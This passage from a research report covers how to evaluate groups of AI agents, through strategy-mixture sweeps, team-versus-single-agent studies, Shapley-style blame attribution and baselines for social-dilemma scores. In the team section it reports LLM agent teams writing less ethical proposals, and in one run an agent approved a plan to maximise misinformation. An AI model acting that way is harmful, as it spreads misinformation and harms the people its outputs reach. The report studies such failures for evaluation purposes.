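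The profiles depend heavily on the tags. In the Melting Pot contest, time pressure, choosing partners and ostracism appeared in exactly the same scenarios, so the data cannot show which of them lowered an entry's score. Tešić and colleagues started with 16 tags and kept seven, after removing duplicates and any tag that wasn't associated with lower scores. They left several entries out of the comparison because the model predicted those entries' scores poorly.

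### Mixtures of hundreds of strategies

Willis and colleagues ran mixture sweeps with groups of up to 256 agents. Asking a language model for every move would have cost too much, so they had each model describe a strategy in plain language and then turn it into a short program. Developers could also read the program before letting it act on anyone's behalf.

The three models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The prompts asked for either a Collective strategy, described with words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", or a Selfish one. Each model wrote 512 strategies for each attitude in each of three games, 9,216 in all. The games were the public goods, collective-risk and shared-resource games described earlier, played for 20 rounds.

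The researchers first ran each program through every sequence of moves its co-players could make in a seven-round, four-player game. The table shows how often the programs cooperated, with Collective strategies first and Selfish ones second.

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68%, 8% | 79%, 19% | 51%, 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39%, 14% | 70%, 22% | 33%, 12% |
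| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67%, 9% | 91%, 24% | 67%, 15% |

Gemini groups were the most robust in the public goods game, where welfare stayed high even when every strategy in the group was Selfish, although Gemini's Collective strategies cooperated least in every game. The cooperation rates don't reflect this robustness because three-quarters of the situations they cover are in the last round, which has the most possible histories. Gemini's Selfish strategies defected in that round, but in earlier rounds they cooperated far more than the other models' Selfish strategies.

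For the sweep, the researchers drew 200 random groups for every split between a model's Collective and Selfish strategies.

- In the public goods game, welfare in Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the Collective share fell to around 40%. GPT groups with a Selfish majority came close to the worst possible total.
- In the collective-risk game, groups did best when about half the strategies were Collective, because only half the players need to contribute. Claude groups needed a Collective share of about 40% to do well, GPT groups 45% and Gemini groups 50%.
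- In the shared-resource game, Gemini groups of four did well with any mixture. In groups of 64, even an all-Collective Gemini group reached only 50% efficiency.

The Gemini result shows that small tests can miss problems, since a tester who tried only groups of four would have seen no reason for concern.

#### When users copy one another

These sweeps mix strategies from a single model. To see what happens when the models meet, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In each generation, the users' agents played four games in random groups. Each user then compared payoffs with one other user, chosen at random, and switched to that user's model and attitude with probability

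1 ÷ (1 + e^(own payoff − other user's payoff))

Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so a user switches half the time if the payoffs are equal and 73% of the time if the other user is ahead by 1, the maximum. A few users also changed model or attitude at random. The table shows averages over 100 simulations, each measured after 2,000 generations.

| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
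|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Large groups did far worse in all three games. One reason is that cooperating players give up more in a large group. In the public goods game, a player that contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues point to another reason. If half of the users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely Collective, and the high payoffs in those groups encourage others to copy their members. A group of 64 will almost never be entirely Collective.

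In the collective-risk game, the large groups did no better than pure free-riders, but the small groups beat the 14% that four players who never contribute would score.

In groups of 64, users with Selfish GPT strategies made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. The collapse might still have happened without GPT-5.4 Mini. A strategy spreads because it earns more than its rivals, so another model's Selfish strategies might have taken over instead. Removing one model and repeating the simulation would test this.

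The simulated users know one another's payoffs and have no switching costs or brand loyalty. Their agents have only two possible actions and cannot communicate. Willis and colleagues treat the results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast. Outcomes were still worse in larger groups when the researchers varied how strongly payoffs influenced users.

### Teams and single agents

The designs so far keep the number of agents the same and change which agents are in the group. In their study of AI organizations, Shen and colleagues at Anthropic instead keep the model the same and compare one agent with a team. Ten of the twelve tasks are consultancy jobs based on conduct for which US federal agencies have taken action against companies. In the other two, the agents write software. One program recommends news articles, and misinformation attracts more views. The other decides which hospital patients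 to treat for sepsis, and treating fewer saves money but misses cases.

As described earlier, teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 were more effective than single agents but behaved less ethically. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also judged the team proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single-agent proposals.

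Dividing up the work seems to be part of the cause. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections did not. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, for example against sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model without explicit safeguards. Review by other agents didn't reliably help. In one run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though its own code was more balanced.

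A group's score therefore cannot be inferred from its members' scores. Testers also cannot assume that a better model will improve the team as much as it improves the single agent. Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5 in both arrangements and compared the gaps in ethics scores, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Team's shortfall, Opus 4.1 | Team's shortfall, Opus 4.5 |
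|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams in two settings. In the news task, it raised both scores by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the arrangement, evaluators have to test the older and newer models both as single agents and in teams.

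The gap also depends on which developer's models are used. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed none overall. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in teams, while GPT-5-mini's teams struggled with basics such as sending emails in the right format. Team structure mattered much less within the consultancy, where results changed little across 90 sampled organisations of 3 to 16 agents.

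### How the choice of co-players affects the results

Changing who is in the group clearly shows an agent's effect only with the co-players the tester has chosen. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports cooperation rates for 25 models, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the two models had different opponents. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 models that played one another as well as scripted opponents, while Opus 4.6 played only scripted ones.

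Opus 4.6 mostly copies its co-player. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after the co-player cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the co-player defected, so its overall rate largely reflects how its opponents behaved. GPT-5 Nano's figures were 2.1% and 1.0%, so it would score low against almost anyone. The two models clearly differ, but the factor of 48 would change with the mix of opponents. Reporting the rates after cooperation and after defection separately gives a result that depends less on that mix.

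The environment also has to bring out differences between the models. In the unmodified dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues used, all the modern models defected throughout, so swapping one for another would have shown no difference. The models differed only under rules that made cooperation worthwhile, such as contracts.

Even the number of agents can change which model ranks first. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied five models in another collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. If all six players contribute an equal share of 2 units every round, the pool reaches exactly 120.

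If one of the six agents skips the last payment, the pool stops at 118 and the agents face a 90% risk of losing what they have left. The five that paid in full have 20 units left, so they average 2. The one that skipped averages 2.2, which is more than the others but far less than the 20 units it would have had if it had paid. In the mixed groups that Huynh and colleagues tested, a single agent often caused this kind of failure. Groups that paid more than they needed to could absorb the shortfall.

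In simulated selection among six agents that all played in one group, the model that paid least did best, and groups reached the target less often. With 30 agents meeting in random groups, a model that paid exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk. In the larger population, agents also compared themselves with members of groups that had avoided the catastrophe.

### Clashes that self-play hides

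Huynh and colleagues also show how self-play can make a habit look like good judgement. Four of their five models paid roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, which is the best result for the group when the risk is above 50%. But four of the five also paid when there was no risk and paying could only lose them money. The researchers then seated each model with five scripted players that never paid. One agent can pay at most 40 units, so the target was out of reach and the best response was to pay nothing, but none of the models did that.

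Agents that cooperate with copies of themselves can still fail to cooperate with other agents. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of all 12 ordered pairings of different models. In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger models always cooperated in self-play and with one another. Every pairing that included the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, ended in mutual defection, because the small model defected and its partner then did the same. The effect was weaker when the models reasoned step by step before choosing.

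Averaging agents' self-play scores can give a poor prediction of how a mixed group will perform. A group of four restrained fishers and a greedy one catches 195 tons, while the average of their self-play scores is (4 × 600 + 125) ÷ 5 = 505 tons.

Mixing models does not always do such damage. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested language models on Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini agent and one to four o4-mini agents scored in between, though the paper calls this evidence preliminary. Hanabi players have no reason to exploit one another, which may be why a weighted average of the single-model scores predicts a mixed team's score better there than in a social dilemma.

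### Copies that make the same mistake

Self-play can also distort a score because copies of one model tend to choose alike. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of a model did well in games that required both players to make the same choice, but badly in games that required different choices. Knowing that the other player was a copy didn't help, because it gave neither agent a reason to be the one that chose differently.

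Suppose two agents must each pick one of two time slots for a job, and both jobs fail if the agents pick the same slot. Two copies of a model that always picks the first slot will fail every time, while two agents that choose at random will fail half the time. A model that always picks the first slot and one that always picks the second will succeed every time, although each always fails in self-play. If the agents had to pick the same slot instead, both models would always succeed in self-play and the mixed pair would always fail.

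Shared mistakes matter most when agents are supposed to check one another. If five reviewers each miss a flaw 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they are copies that miss the same flaws, all five will miss it once in ten. Each reviewer's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing them one at a time cannot reveal the difference. The tester has to count how often the whole group fails together, then repeat the test with reviewers built on different models that have similar error rates.

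## Attribution by dividing up the group's outcome

A tester can measure how much one fisher changed the group's catch by replacing that agent. But if the tester does this for each of the five fishers, the differences will rarely add up to what the group gained or lost. A principal seeking compensation for a ruined lake needs shares that add up to the total loss. Cooperative game theory, which studies how a group can divide what its members achieve together, offers several ways to compute them.

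### Three formulas

Let N be the set of all n agents in a run. For any set S of these agents, v(S) is the outcome when the agents in S behave as before and a stand-in replaces each of the others. The outcome can be any group measure, such as total catch or survival time.

Leave-one-out replaces one agent and keeps the rest:

leave-one-out share of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also counts the difference an agent makes to smaller sets. Imagine a run with stand-ins in every seat, and let the real agents take their seats one at a time in random order. Agent i's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome when i sits down:

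φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of agents in S, and the first bracket is the chance that exactly those agents arrive before i. The Banzhaf value averages the same differences but gives every set equal weight:

βᵢ = sum over all S without i of [v(S with i) − v(S)] ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

The Shapley value is the only formula with all four of these properties:

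- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the real run and a run with only stand-ins.
- Symmetry: two agents that make the same difference to every set get equal shares.
- Dummy: an agent that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two measures, an agent's share of the score is the same weighted sum of its shares of the measures.

Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value have the last three properties but not efficiency. Linearity helps when a score is a weighted sum of measures, because the tester can work out shares for each measure and apply the weights afterwards. It doesn't help when a score multiplies measures together.

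### Three greedy fishers

In run F, each of the five agents takes 6 tons a month, and the lake could supply 20 tons more. Suppose three of them become greedy and take 20 tons each. If only one did, the group would take 44 tons and the lake would refill. Any two would empty the lake in month 3, and all three would empty it in month 2.

Now suppose the greedy agents take only 15 tons each. With two of them, the group takes 48 tons a month and the lake survives. With three, it takes 57 tons and the lake collapses in month 3. The table counts a collapse as 1, and the stand-in is a cautious agent that takes 6 tons.

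| Method | Any two suffice (20 tons each) | All three are necessary (15 tons each) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 each, 0 in total | 1 each, 3 in total |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 each, 3/2 in total | 1/4 each, 3/4 in total |
| Shapley | 1/3 each, 1 in total | 1/3 each, 1 in total |

In the first case, leave-one-out assigns no blame to any agent, because removing one greedy agent leaves two others who would still have destroyed the lake. The Shapley value assigns each greedy agent a third of the blame. The lake collapses when the second greedy agent joins, and each of the three is the second to join in a third of the possible orders.

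The two cases have the same Shapley value but call for different remedies. Persuading one agent to hold back would save the lake in the second case but not in the first. Leave-one-out scores differ between the cases, so both measures are worth reporting.

A finer measure of the outcome can also change the result. If the tester measures how long the lake lasts instead of whether it collapses, leave-one-out attributes one lost month to each 20-ton agent, because removing any one of the three makes the lake last three months instead of two.

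### What takes the removed agent's place

The choice of stand-in can matter more than the choice of formula. One group in the mixture sweep has four restrained agents, who each ask for 10 tons a month, and one greedy agent, who asks for 15. They catch 195 tons before the lake dies in month 4. The table shows each agent's leave-one-out share of that total under three choices of stand-in. One of these, the average agent, takes 11 tons a month, the mean for this group.

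| Stand-in | Total without the greedy agent | Greedy agent's share | Total without one restrained agent | Restrained agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (an empty seat) | 480 | −285 | 540 | −345 |
| A restrained agent | 600 | −405 | 195 | 0 |
| An average agent | 293 | −98 | 184 | +11 |

Scoring each agent by removing it and leaving its seat empty makes every restrained agent look worse than the greedy one. Any four agents in this group can fish all year without harming the lake, so removing any one agent saves it. The remaining agents catch more when the removed agent is a restrained one, because the greedy agent is still fishing.

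The Shapley values for the same run still depend on whether absent agents' seats are left empty or filled by restrained stand-ins. With empty seats, the greedy agent adds 180 tons when it joins three or fewer restrained agents and reduces the group's total by 285 tons when it joins all four. Its Shapley value is therefore (4 × 180 − 285) ÷ 5 = 87 tons, compared with 27 for each restrained agent, which makes it the group's best member. With restrained stand-ins, its value is −405 tons and the others get zero, which makes it the sole cause of the group's loss.

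Each stand-in suits a different question. An empty seat works for deciding whether to admit another agent. A restrained stand-in works for judging conduct, but someone has to define proper conduct first. An average stand-in compares an agent with common practice, so a greedy agent among equally greedy agents gets a share of zero.

### From agents to models

A developer usually wants to assess a model, which may run several of the agents. Suppose model X runs two of the three 20-ton fishers and model Y runs the third. Adding up the agents' Shapley values gives X two-thirds of the blame and Y one-third. But if the tester treats each model as a single unit and replaces all its agents together, X gets all the blame and Y none, because X's two agents destroy the lake with or without Y's agent, which can't destroy it alone.

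The Owen value is a version of the Shapley value for agents that belong to groups. It gives each agent a share, but counts only the orders in which each model's agents arrive consecutively. In this example, it gives each of X's agents half of the blame and Y's agent none.

Copies also change other developers' shares. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, each run one 20-ton fisher, so each has a third of the blame. Z's developer then replaces one of the cautious agents with a second greedy one. X's agent behaves as before, but X's share falls to a quarter if the tester adds up agents' shares, or to a sixth if the tester treats each model as one unit.

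Shapley values can also give a developer more credit for supplying more copies of the same agent. If any one of ten identical agents could do a job alone, each gets a tenth of the credit, so a developer that supplies nine of them gets 90% and its rival gets 10%. If the credit is divided among models instead of agents, each developer gets half. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025), which proposes Shapley values as training rewards for teams of language models, is therefore too optimistic when it argues that duplicating another agent's work earns almost nothing. A tester should state the number of copies and whether credit was divided among agents or models.

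### Bringing in all agents at once

The exact Shapley value requires the outcome for every possible set of agents, which means 32 sets for five agents and more than a billion for thirty. Testers can instead sample some of the orders in which agents could join the group, but each sampled order still requires many reruns.

The Aumann–Shapley value, named after Shapley and the mathematician Robert Aumann, avoids these reruns by increasing every agent's participation gradually and at the same time. It works as follows:

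1. Describe what each agent did by a number zᵢ, such as how often it posted. Choose a baseline, usually zero.
2. Write the group outcome as a smooth function f of all these numbers.
3. Multiply all the numbers by the same fraction τ, and let τ rise from 0 to 1.
4. At each value of τ, calculate how fast f rises when only agent i's number increases.
5. Average that rate over the whole path and multiply it by zᵢ.

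With a baseline of zero, the formula is

φᵢ = zᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂zᵢ evaluated at τz) dτ

and the shares add up to f(z) − f(0). If several numbers describe each agent, the tester adds up the results for each number.

An example adapted from *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) has three users with activity levels of 1, 1 and 2. The outcome is the sum of the interactions between each pair, f = z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ = 5. For the third user, the rate in step 4 is z₁ + z₂, which rises from 0 to 2 along the path and averages 1. Multiplying this average by the user's activity level of 2 gives 2, or 40% of the total. The other two users get 1.5 each, or 30%.

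This method needs a formula for the outcome, which is a serious limitation. A tester can write equality as a formula over payoffs, but that formula doesn't include how one agent's fishing changed the others' payoffs. The outcome also jumps when the lake falls below 5 tons and collapses, so the tester would have to replace the actual collapse rule with a smooth approximation.

### The Bluesky study

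*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* applies the method to public records of 1,671,587 active users of the social network Bluesky over two weeks in April 2026. The users are humans, not AI agents, but the records serve as a test of attribution at a scale that language-model simulations are beginning to reach.

For each of five topics, the researchers gave every user three scores, for followers, posts on the topic and replies received, all on a logarithmic scale. One of their indicators, "heat", multiplies the group's averages of the three scores and takes the logarithm of one plus the result. A user's Aumann–Shapley share of heat is the average of the user's shares of the group's total follower, post and reply scores. Computing these shares for a million users took about nine milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes for sampled Shapley values.

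The researchers then repeated the calculation on panels of 100 users, a size that a small simulation might use. They drew a biased panel from the most visible 5% of users and compared it with a uniformly random one. The table shows how much of the heat on a technology topic, "Mythos", went to the most-followed tenth of users.

| Users included | Share of the most-followed tenth |
|---|---|
| All 1.67 million | 24% |
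| Biased panel of 100 | 48% |
| Biased panel of 10,000 | 51% |
| Random panel of 100 | 11% |
| Random panel of 100,000 | 23% |

Enlarging the biased panel to 10,000 didn't help, because the extra users came from the same visible 5%. Small random panels had the opposite error and rarely included the few users with very large shares.

An indicator is linear if it is an average of separate contributions, one from each user. The study's main theorem is that, for linear indicators, the shares from a small panel can always be converted to shares in the full population by multiplying them all by the same factor. There is no such guarantee for nonlinear indicators. In the three-user example, a panel without the second user gives the other two 50% each, but their correct shares are 30% and 40%, which would require different factors, 0.6 and 0.8.

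Average payoff is linear in the agents' payoffs, but the Gini coefficient is not, because the effect of one agent's payoff depends on the others' payoffs. The researchers measured how much error remained after the best single correction, on a scale where 0 means the correction removed all the error and 1 means it removed none. The remaining error was 0.10 to 0.30 for heat and 0.97 to 0.98 for a version of the Gini coefficient that doesn't divide by the average. The theorem doesn't prove that every nonlinear indicator fails, or predict how large the errors will be.

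It also doesn't explain the gap between 48% and 24%, because multiplying everyone's share by the same factor doesn't change the split between groups of panel members. The gap was wider for a linear indicator, at 96% against 17%. The researchers acknowledge that most of the discrepancy comes from who is in the panel. A tester who studies only the most active agents in a large population can expect the same problem, whatever the indicator.

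The researchers also state that a large share does not show what would have happened without the user. A user with many followers gets some of the credit for a topic's heat even if they never posted on it, because the formula includes follower counts.

### Shares in teams of language models

Small teams are practical to rerun with an agent removed or replaced. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed each agent's share of the outcome for teams of four to six GPT-5.4 agents on tasks such as office work and programming. On planning tasks set in Minecraft, they compared ways to replace an agent. In teams with an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work, deleting agents concentrated the shares on a few roles that the team couldn't function without. Keeping every role but switching the agent to a weaker model spread the shares much more evenly, so the orchestrator's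 job may be indispensable even if a cheaper model could do it.

Leave-one-out identified the key agents about as well as methods that test many sets of agents, at 2.2 to 11.9 times lower cost. It may have worked because these teams consisted of specialists, who can rarely cover for one another. With interchangeable agents, it could fail as it does for the three 20-ton fishers.

Lu and colleagues also tested a shortcut in which a language model predicts how the team would have done without a given agent. On the planning tasks, its predictions were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases, usually because it predicted success and the team failed. More capable models were not consistently better at this.

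*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses a language model to trace each point in the team's final answer back through the transcript to the statements that support it. If a point depends on statements from two agents, those agents split the credit. In a medical team of three agents, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than rerunning the task with every subset of the agents, and it ranked the agents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.81. In other teams, some agents that contributed little to the answer could still do great damage when they failed.

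An agent's share also depends on what the tester measures. In a medical team that Lu and colleagues audited, some agents improved diagnostic accuracy but lowered the team's ethics score, which a single share for each agent would have hidden.

### Tracing failures from transcripts

Another approach is to find the single mistake that ruined a run. Researchers usually define this decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The definition works for a team with one task, but not for the three 20-ton fishers, because correcting only one of them would not have saved the lake.

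Accuracy has improved but is still limited. The standard test, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. In October 2026, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the responsible agent in up to 72.3% of these runs and the exact step in up to 52.7%. It maps how each step uses earlier ones and follows errors through that map. A month later, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reported better step accuracy on Who&When than ten other methods, but DeFA wasn't among them.

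Scores are much higher when researchers plant the errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), a larger test, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 runs that had succeeded but failed once a single error was inserted. This guarantees that the labelled step caused the failure. The method in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 90.9% of the text runs from this test. It did so in only 27.1% of 218 failures that arose naturally in other systems, even though the researchers had trained it on failures of that kind.

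Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found one reason for such high scores. In one of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning almost always stops right after the planted error. Picking the last step that contains any reasoning therefore finds the error in 99.7% of runs, without using the content of the text. GPT-4.1, which doesn't rely on this clue, scored 58.8%. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

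Even a reader who spots the right step has not shown that it caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a transcript alone cannot separate a cause from something that accompanies the failure. They want researchers to restore the run to a point partway through, change only the suspected cause and let the agents continue.

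Restoring the saved data may not be enough to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. At the higher of two failure rates, 20 continued differently from the original run, although the saved data were identical, because the data did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position made all 24 match. Without checking for this problem, a tester could mistake a random difference for the effect of the change.

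### Contribution, causation and responsibility

An agent's contribution is its share of the group's outcome, which depends on the chosen formula and the stand-in used to replace the agent. An agent is a cause of the outcome if its behaviour helped to bring it about. Responsibility also depends on what the agent, or the people behind it, could and should have done.

A common test of causation handles cases where several causes each suffice. Under this test, an agent is a cause if it belongs to some set of agents that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that agent. Leave-one-out gives each 20-ton fisher zero, but all three are causes under this test because any two of them were enough.

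*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) combines this idea with the Shapley value. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have failed to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Each car's stand-in is a car that does its best to avoid the crash.

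| Cars that don't brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Neither (both try to stop) | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The first car's share is ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that neither could have avoided. Both cars did the same thing, but the first gets more blame because it was better able to stop.

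This may be fair if the second car's poor grip was bad luck. But if its brakes had failed completely, its share would have been zero and the first car's share would have been 0.8. A developer could reduce its share of the blame by building worse brakes, because the calculation covers only the decision at the junction, not the decision to put the car on the road. Mu and Najib do not claim to formalise moral responsibility.

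### Holding a developer to its share

Suppose three developers each supplied one of the 20-ton fishers. Each can correctly say that the lake would have died even without its agent. If compensation were based on leave-one-out scores, the people who relied on the lake would get nothing. Shapley shares add up to the whole loss and apply the same rule to every developer. Mu and Najib also show that an agent's share never falls when its influence on the outcome grows, so under their rule a developer cannot reduce its share of the blame by doing more damage.

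The objection is that the bill depends on choices the run doesn't settle. Depending on the stand-in, a developer could owe for 405 lost tons or deserve credit for 87. A rival can reduce the developer's share by adding more greedy agents. If there are a hundred greedy agents and any two are enough to cause the damage, each developer would pay for 1% of it, which may be less than its agent gained by overfishing. The developer may also have had little control over the outcome, since the principals write the instructions and decide how many copies to run.

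These objections are weaker if the parties settle on the stand-in and the unit before the run, and if a separate inquiry has already found them at fault. Computed shares are then a reasonable way to split the cost, but they are still a poor way to decide who is at fault, because they don't reflect what a developer knew about its agent or whether the developer could have prevented the overfishing.

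## What score would be acceptable

Developers can argue about their shares of a loss only once everyone agrees that there was one. A dead lake is an obvious loss, but most results are harder to judge because the judgment depends on what they are compared with. In 2024, groups of GPT-4o agents obtained 55% of the sustainable harvest across GovSim's three settings. That is far below what the resource could have supplied, but more than three times what an immediate collapse yields.

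| Yardstick | What a tester can conclude if a group matches it | Outcomes it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible result | The group wasted nothing | Welfare |
| Equilibrium of selfish agents | The group did no worse than self-interest predicts | Welfare and exploitability |
| Random or rule-based agents | The model does at least as well as a simple program | Sustainability and welfare, as a minimum |
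| Human groups in the same task | Agents could take over the task without lowering the score | Sustainability and equality |
| The situation without AI agents | Using the agents has not made matters worse | Welfare and equality, including effects on outsiders |

### The best possible result

Efficiency scores use this yardstick. It suits welfare because a shortfall has a plain meaning, namely how much the agents wasted or destroyed.

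Huynh and colleagues warn that a simple pass mark can hide such a shortfall. In their collective-risk game, six players with 40 units each must together pay at least 120 units into a pool. The group reaches this target, and has a success rate of 100%, whether every player pays 20 and keeps 20 or pays all 40 and keeps nothing.

The best possible score is a poor target for other outcomes. Perfect equality is wrong if the principals have unequal claims, and a player that always defects has zero exploitability. Even maximum welfare can be a poor target, since the agents in the fishery can reach the maximum of 650 tons, as in run D, only by emptying the lake in the last month.

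### Selfish play and the price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a group can lose through selfish play:

price of anarchy = best possible total ÷ total in the worst Nash equilibrium

In a fishery that everyone knows will end after T months, the best total is 50T + 50 tons. The worst equilibrium is the scramble in month 1, which yields 100 tons. The price of anarchy is therefore (50T + 50) ÷ 100 = (T + 1) ÷ 2, which rises with the length of the fishery, from 6.5 for twelve months to 12.5 for twenty-four.

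When a game has several equilibria, the standard for an acceptable score depends on which one the tester picks. In one round of the collective-risk game that Willis and colleagues used, a group of 64 earns 64 units if nobody contributes and 160 if exactly half do, and both outcomes are equilibria. If nobody contributes, an agent that started contributing would lose one unit and gain nothing. If exactly half contribute, a contributor that stopped would save one unit but lose two. The price of anarchy is 160 ÷ 64 = 2.5, even though the best equilibrium is also the best possible outcome. A group that earns 100 units does better than the first equilibrium but much worse than the second.

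The yardstick works for exploitability, which is zero in any equilibrium, but not for equality. In GovSim, even groups that race to take fish from the lake score about 90% on equality on average, and a cooperative group could easily score lower.

### Simple programs

Five agents that each ask for a random amount between 0 and 100 tons collapse the lake's fish stock in the first month more than 99% of the time, and catch about 100 tons in total. Four of the models in GovSim's 2024 results did no better.

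A slightly more complex program does as well as any model could. If each agent always takes a tenth of the fish in the lake, the group catches 600 tons, divides them equally and leaves the lake full. A language model that lets the fish die out has therefore done worse than a program with a single one-line rule.

The same program does badly against a greedy co-player. If one of the five agents takes 15 tons a month instead, the lake's stock collapses in month 6. A rule-based baseline can be hard to beat on one outcome and easy to beat on another, so the tester should run it through every part of the test.

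### Human groups

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues Roy Gardner and James Walker ran the best-known laboratory experiments on shared resources. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) summarises the results. In each round, every subject divided tokens between a shared pool and a safe alternative that paid five cents a token. The pool paid well at first, but its yield fell when the group invested too much. The table shows what share of the maximum return the groups obtained.

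| Tokens per round | What subjects could do besides invest | Share of the maximum return | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing | 37% | none to break |
| 10 | Talk face to face before each round | close to 100% | 5% |
| 25 | Nothing | −3% | none to break |
| 25 | Talk face to face before each round | 62% | 13% |
| 25 | Pay a fee to fine one another | 39% before the cost of fees and fines | none to break |
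| 25 | Talk once, then fine one another | 85%, or 69% after costs | not given |
| 25 | Agree on their own rules and fines | 93% | 4% |

The subjects did best when they wrote their own rules, but the last row covers only the four groups out of six that reached an agreement. The other two averaged 56%. Groups that can agree on rules may also be better at cooperating, so the rules may not explain all of the difference. Fines alone produced no gain after subtracting what the subjects paid for them.

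These results don't give a single human baseline, because with 25 tokens the score ranges from −3% to 93% depending on what the subjects were allowed to do. GovSim's agents can talk after every harvest, so the fair comparison is with people who can also talk. A baseline from people who couldn't talk would make the acceptable score far too low. The people would also need to play GovSim's fishery game, because percentages from Ostrom's token game don't carry over to it.

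People who can't talk to each other may do no better than simple programs. Ostrom describes a 1997 simulation in which Peter Deadman gave artificial agents rules of thumb like those the human subjects had reported, such as investing more whenever the pool had just paid over five cents a token. Like the human groups, the groups of artificial agents did about as well as the equilibrium predicts with 10 tokens and earned close to nothing with 25. In the early rounds with 25 tokens, people did much worse than the equilibrium, so the score predicted for selfish play isn't a lower limit.

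Survival rates vary just as much among groups of people. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which groups of four received money from a shared pool and decided how much to return, and the returned money grew. The players could not talk. Forty groups played under each of four rules for sharing out the pool.

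| How the pool was shared out | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Gini coefficient (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | 0.1 |
| Half equally, half by what each player had returned | 30% | 0.1 |
| By what each player had returned | 60%, none with all four players still active | 0.4 |
| By an AI system trained to maximise the players' total gains | 65% | 0.2 |

Low inequality often coincided with a collapse, as it did in GovSim, so a human baseline for equality should come from groups that sustained the resource.

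### The situation without the agents

People affected by a deployment would naturally ask whether they are better off than before. By that standard, the price-setting agents in the shop example did harm, because the customers lost more than the shops gained.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this yardstick for cyber attacks and biological weapons. For each type of attack they calculate

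expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

with and without AI, and count only the difference.

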